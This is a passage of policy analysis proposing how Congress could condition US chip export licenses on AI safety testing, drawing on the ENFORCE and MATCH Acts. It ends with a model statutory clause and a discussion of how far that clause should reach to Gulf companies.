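Congress should define the dangers more carefully than the ENFORCE Act did. That bill covered systems with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security and foreign policy. Cremean warns that this could include face recognition in airports and shops. A safety statute should name the harms, so that BIS could not use it to test AI systems for qualities unrelated to safety.

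Congress could borrow from the MATCH Act to give BIS authority after chips are exported. The bill, as written in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would require a license to service chipmaking equipment already installed at certain foreign factories. A safety statute could similarly require permission to repair chips in a data center that had ignored the safety conditions. BIS would then have some influence over the company after the last chips were delivered.

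Congress could also follow the MATCH Act's approach to reducing conflict with other governments. Officials would first have to ask allied countries to adopt similar controls, and would extend American controls to those countries only if they had not acted within 240 days. Congress could likewise tell BIS to seek an agreement on testing with the Gulf state. No American statute can make a foreign government admit inspectors, so an agreement would still be more useful than a broader claim of jurisdiction.

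The MATCH Act is a poor model for court review, though, because it copies ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. A safety statute with the same exemption would leave companies with almost no way to challenge a bad test. Ordinary review would make BIS slower and require it to explain technical judgments to judges who may know little about AI. It still seems justified when the agency could stop a company's research, and judges could examine secret test materials in private.

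Congress often gives new powers an expiry date, and they can lapse, as the Defense Production Act did in 2025. The MATCH Act would expire after five years but would preserve obligations that companies had already incurred. A safety statute would need the same protection. Otherwise, a company could wait for the statute to lapse and then start a training run that BIS had refused to allow.

The following model clause is the author's own and comes from no bill:

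> (a) As a condition of any license or other authorization for advanced chips, the Secretary may require the recipient to test covered models for severe risks before deployment, report incidents involving such risks within 72 hours of discovery, and obtain the Secretary's consent for training runs above a published size. The Secretary may refuse consent only because of a severe risk. (b) A "severe risk" is a substantial risk that a model will contribute to mass casualties, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or the loss of human control over the model, whether or not anyone intends that result. (c) A "covered model" is any model above a published size that the recipient trains or runs, in any country and on any hardware, while it holds the licensed chips. The conditions continue even if the chips would no longer need a license. (d) The Secretary shall publish the standard for each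 test, but may keep test materials secret. The Secretary shall keep reports confidential, but may issue warnings that do not identify the recipient. (e) Despite section 4821, an exporter or recipient may seek review of a condition under chapter 7 of title 5.

Paragraph (c) would probably draw the most objections abroad. It would let BIS regulate a model that the Gulf company had trained entirely on Chinese chips, just because the company also owned some American ones. Without paragraph (c), the company could avoid the tests by moving its riskiest work to the Chinese chips. Congress could reduce the objections by applying the paragraph only to companies that hold a large number of licensed chips, perhaps 10,000. A university with 16 chips would then have no new duties, but the Gulf company, with 50,000, would still have to accept the supervision or go without the American chips.
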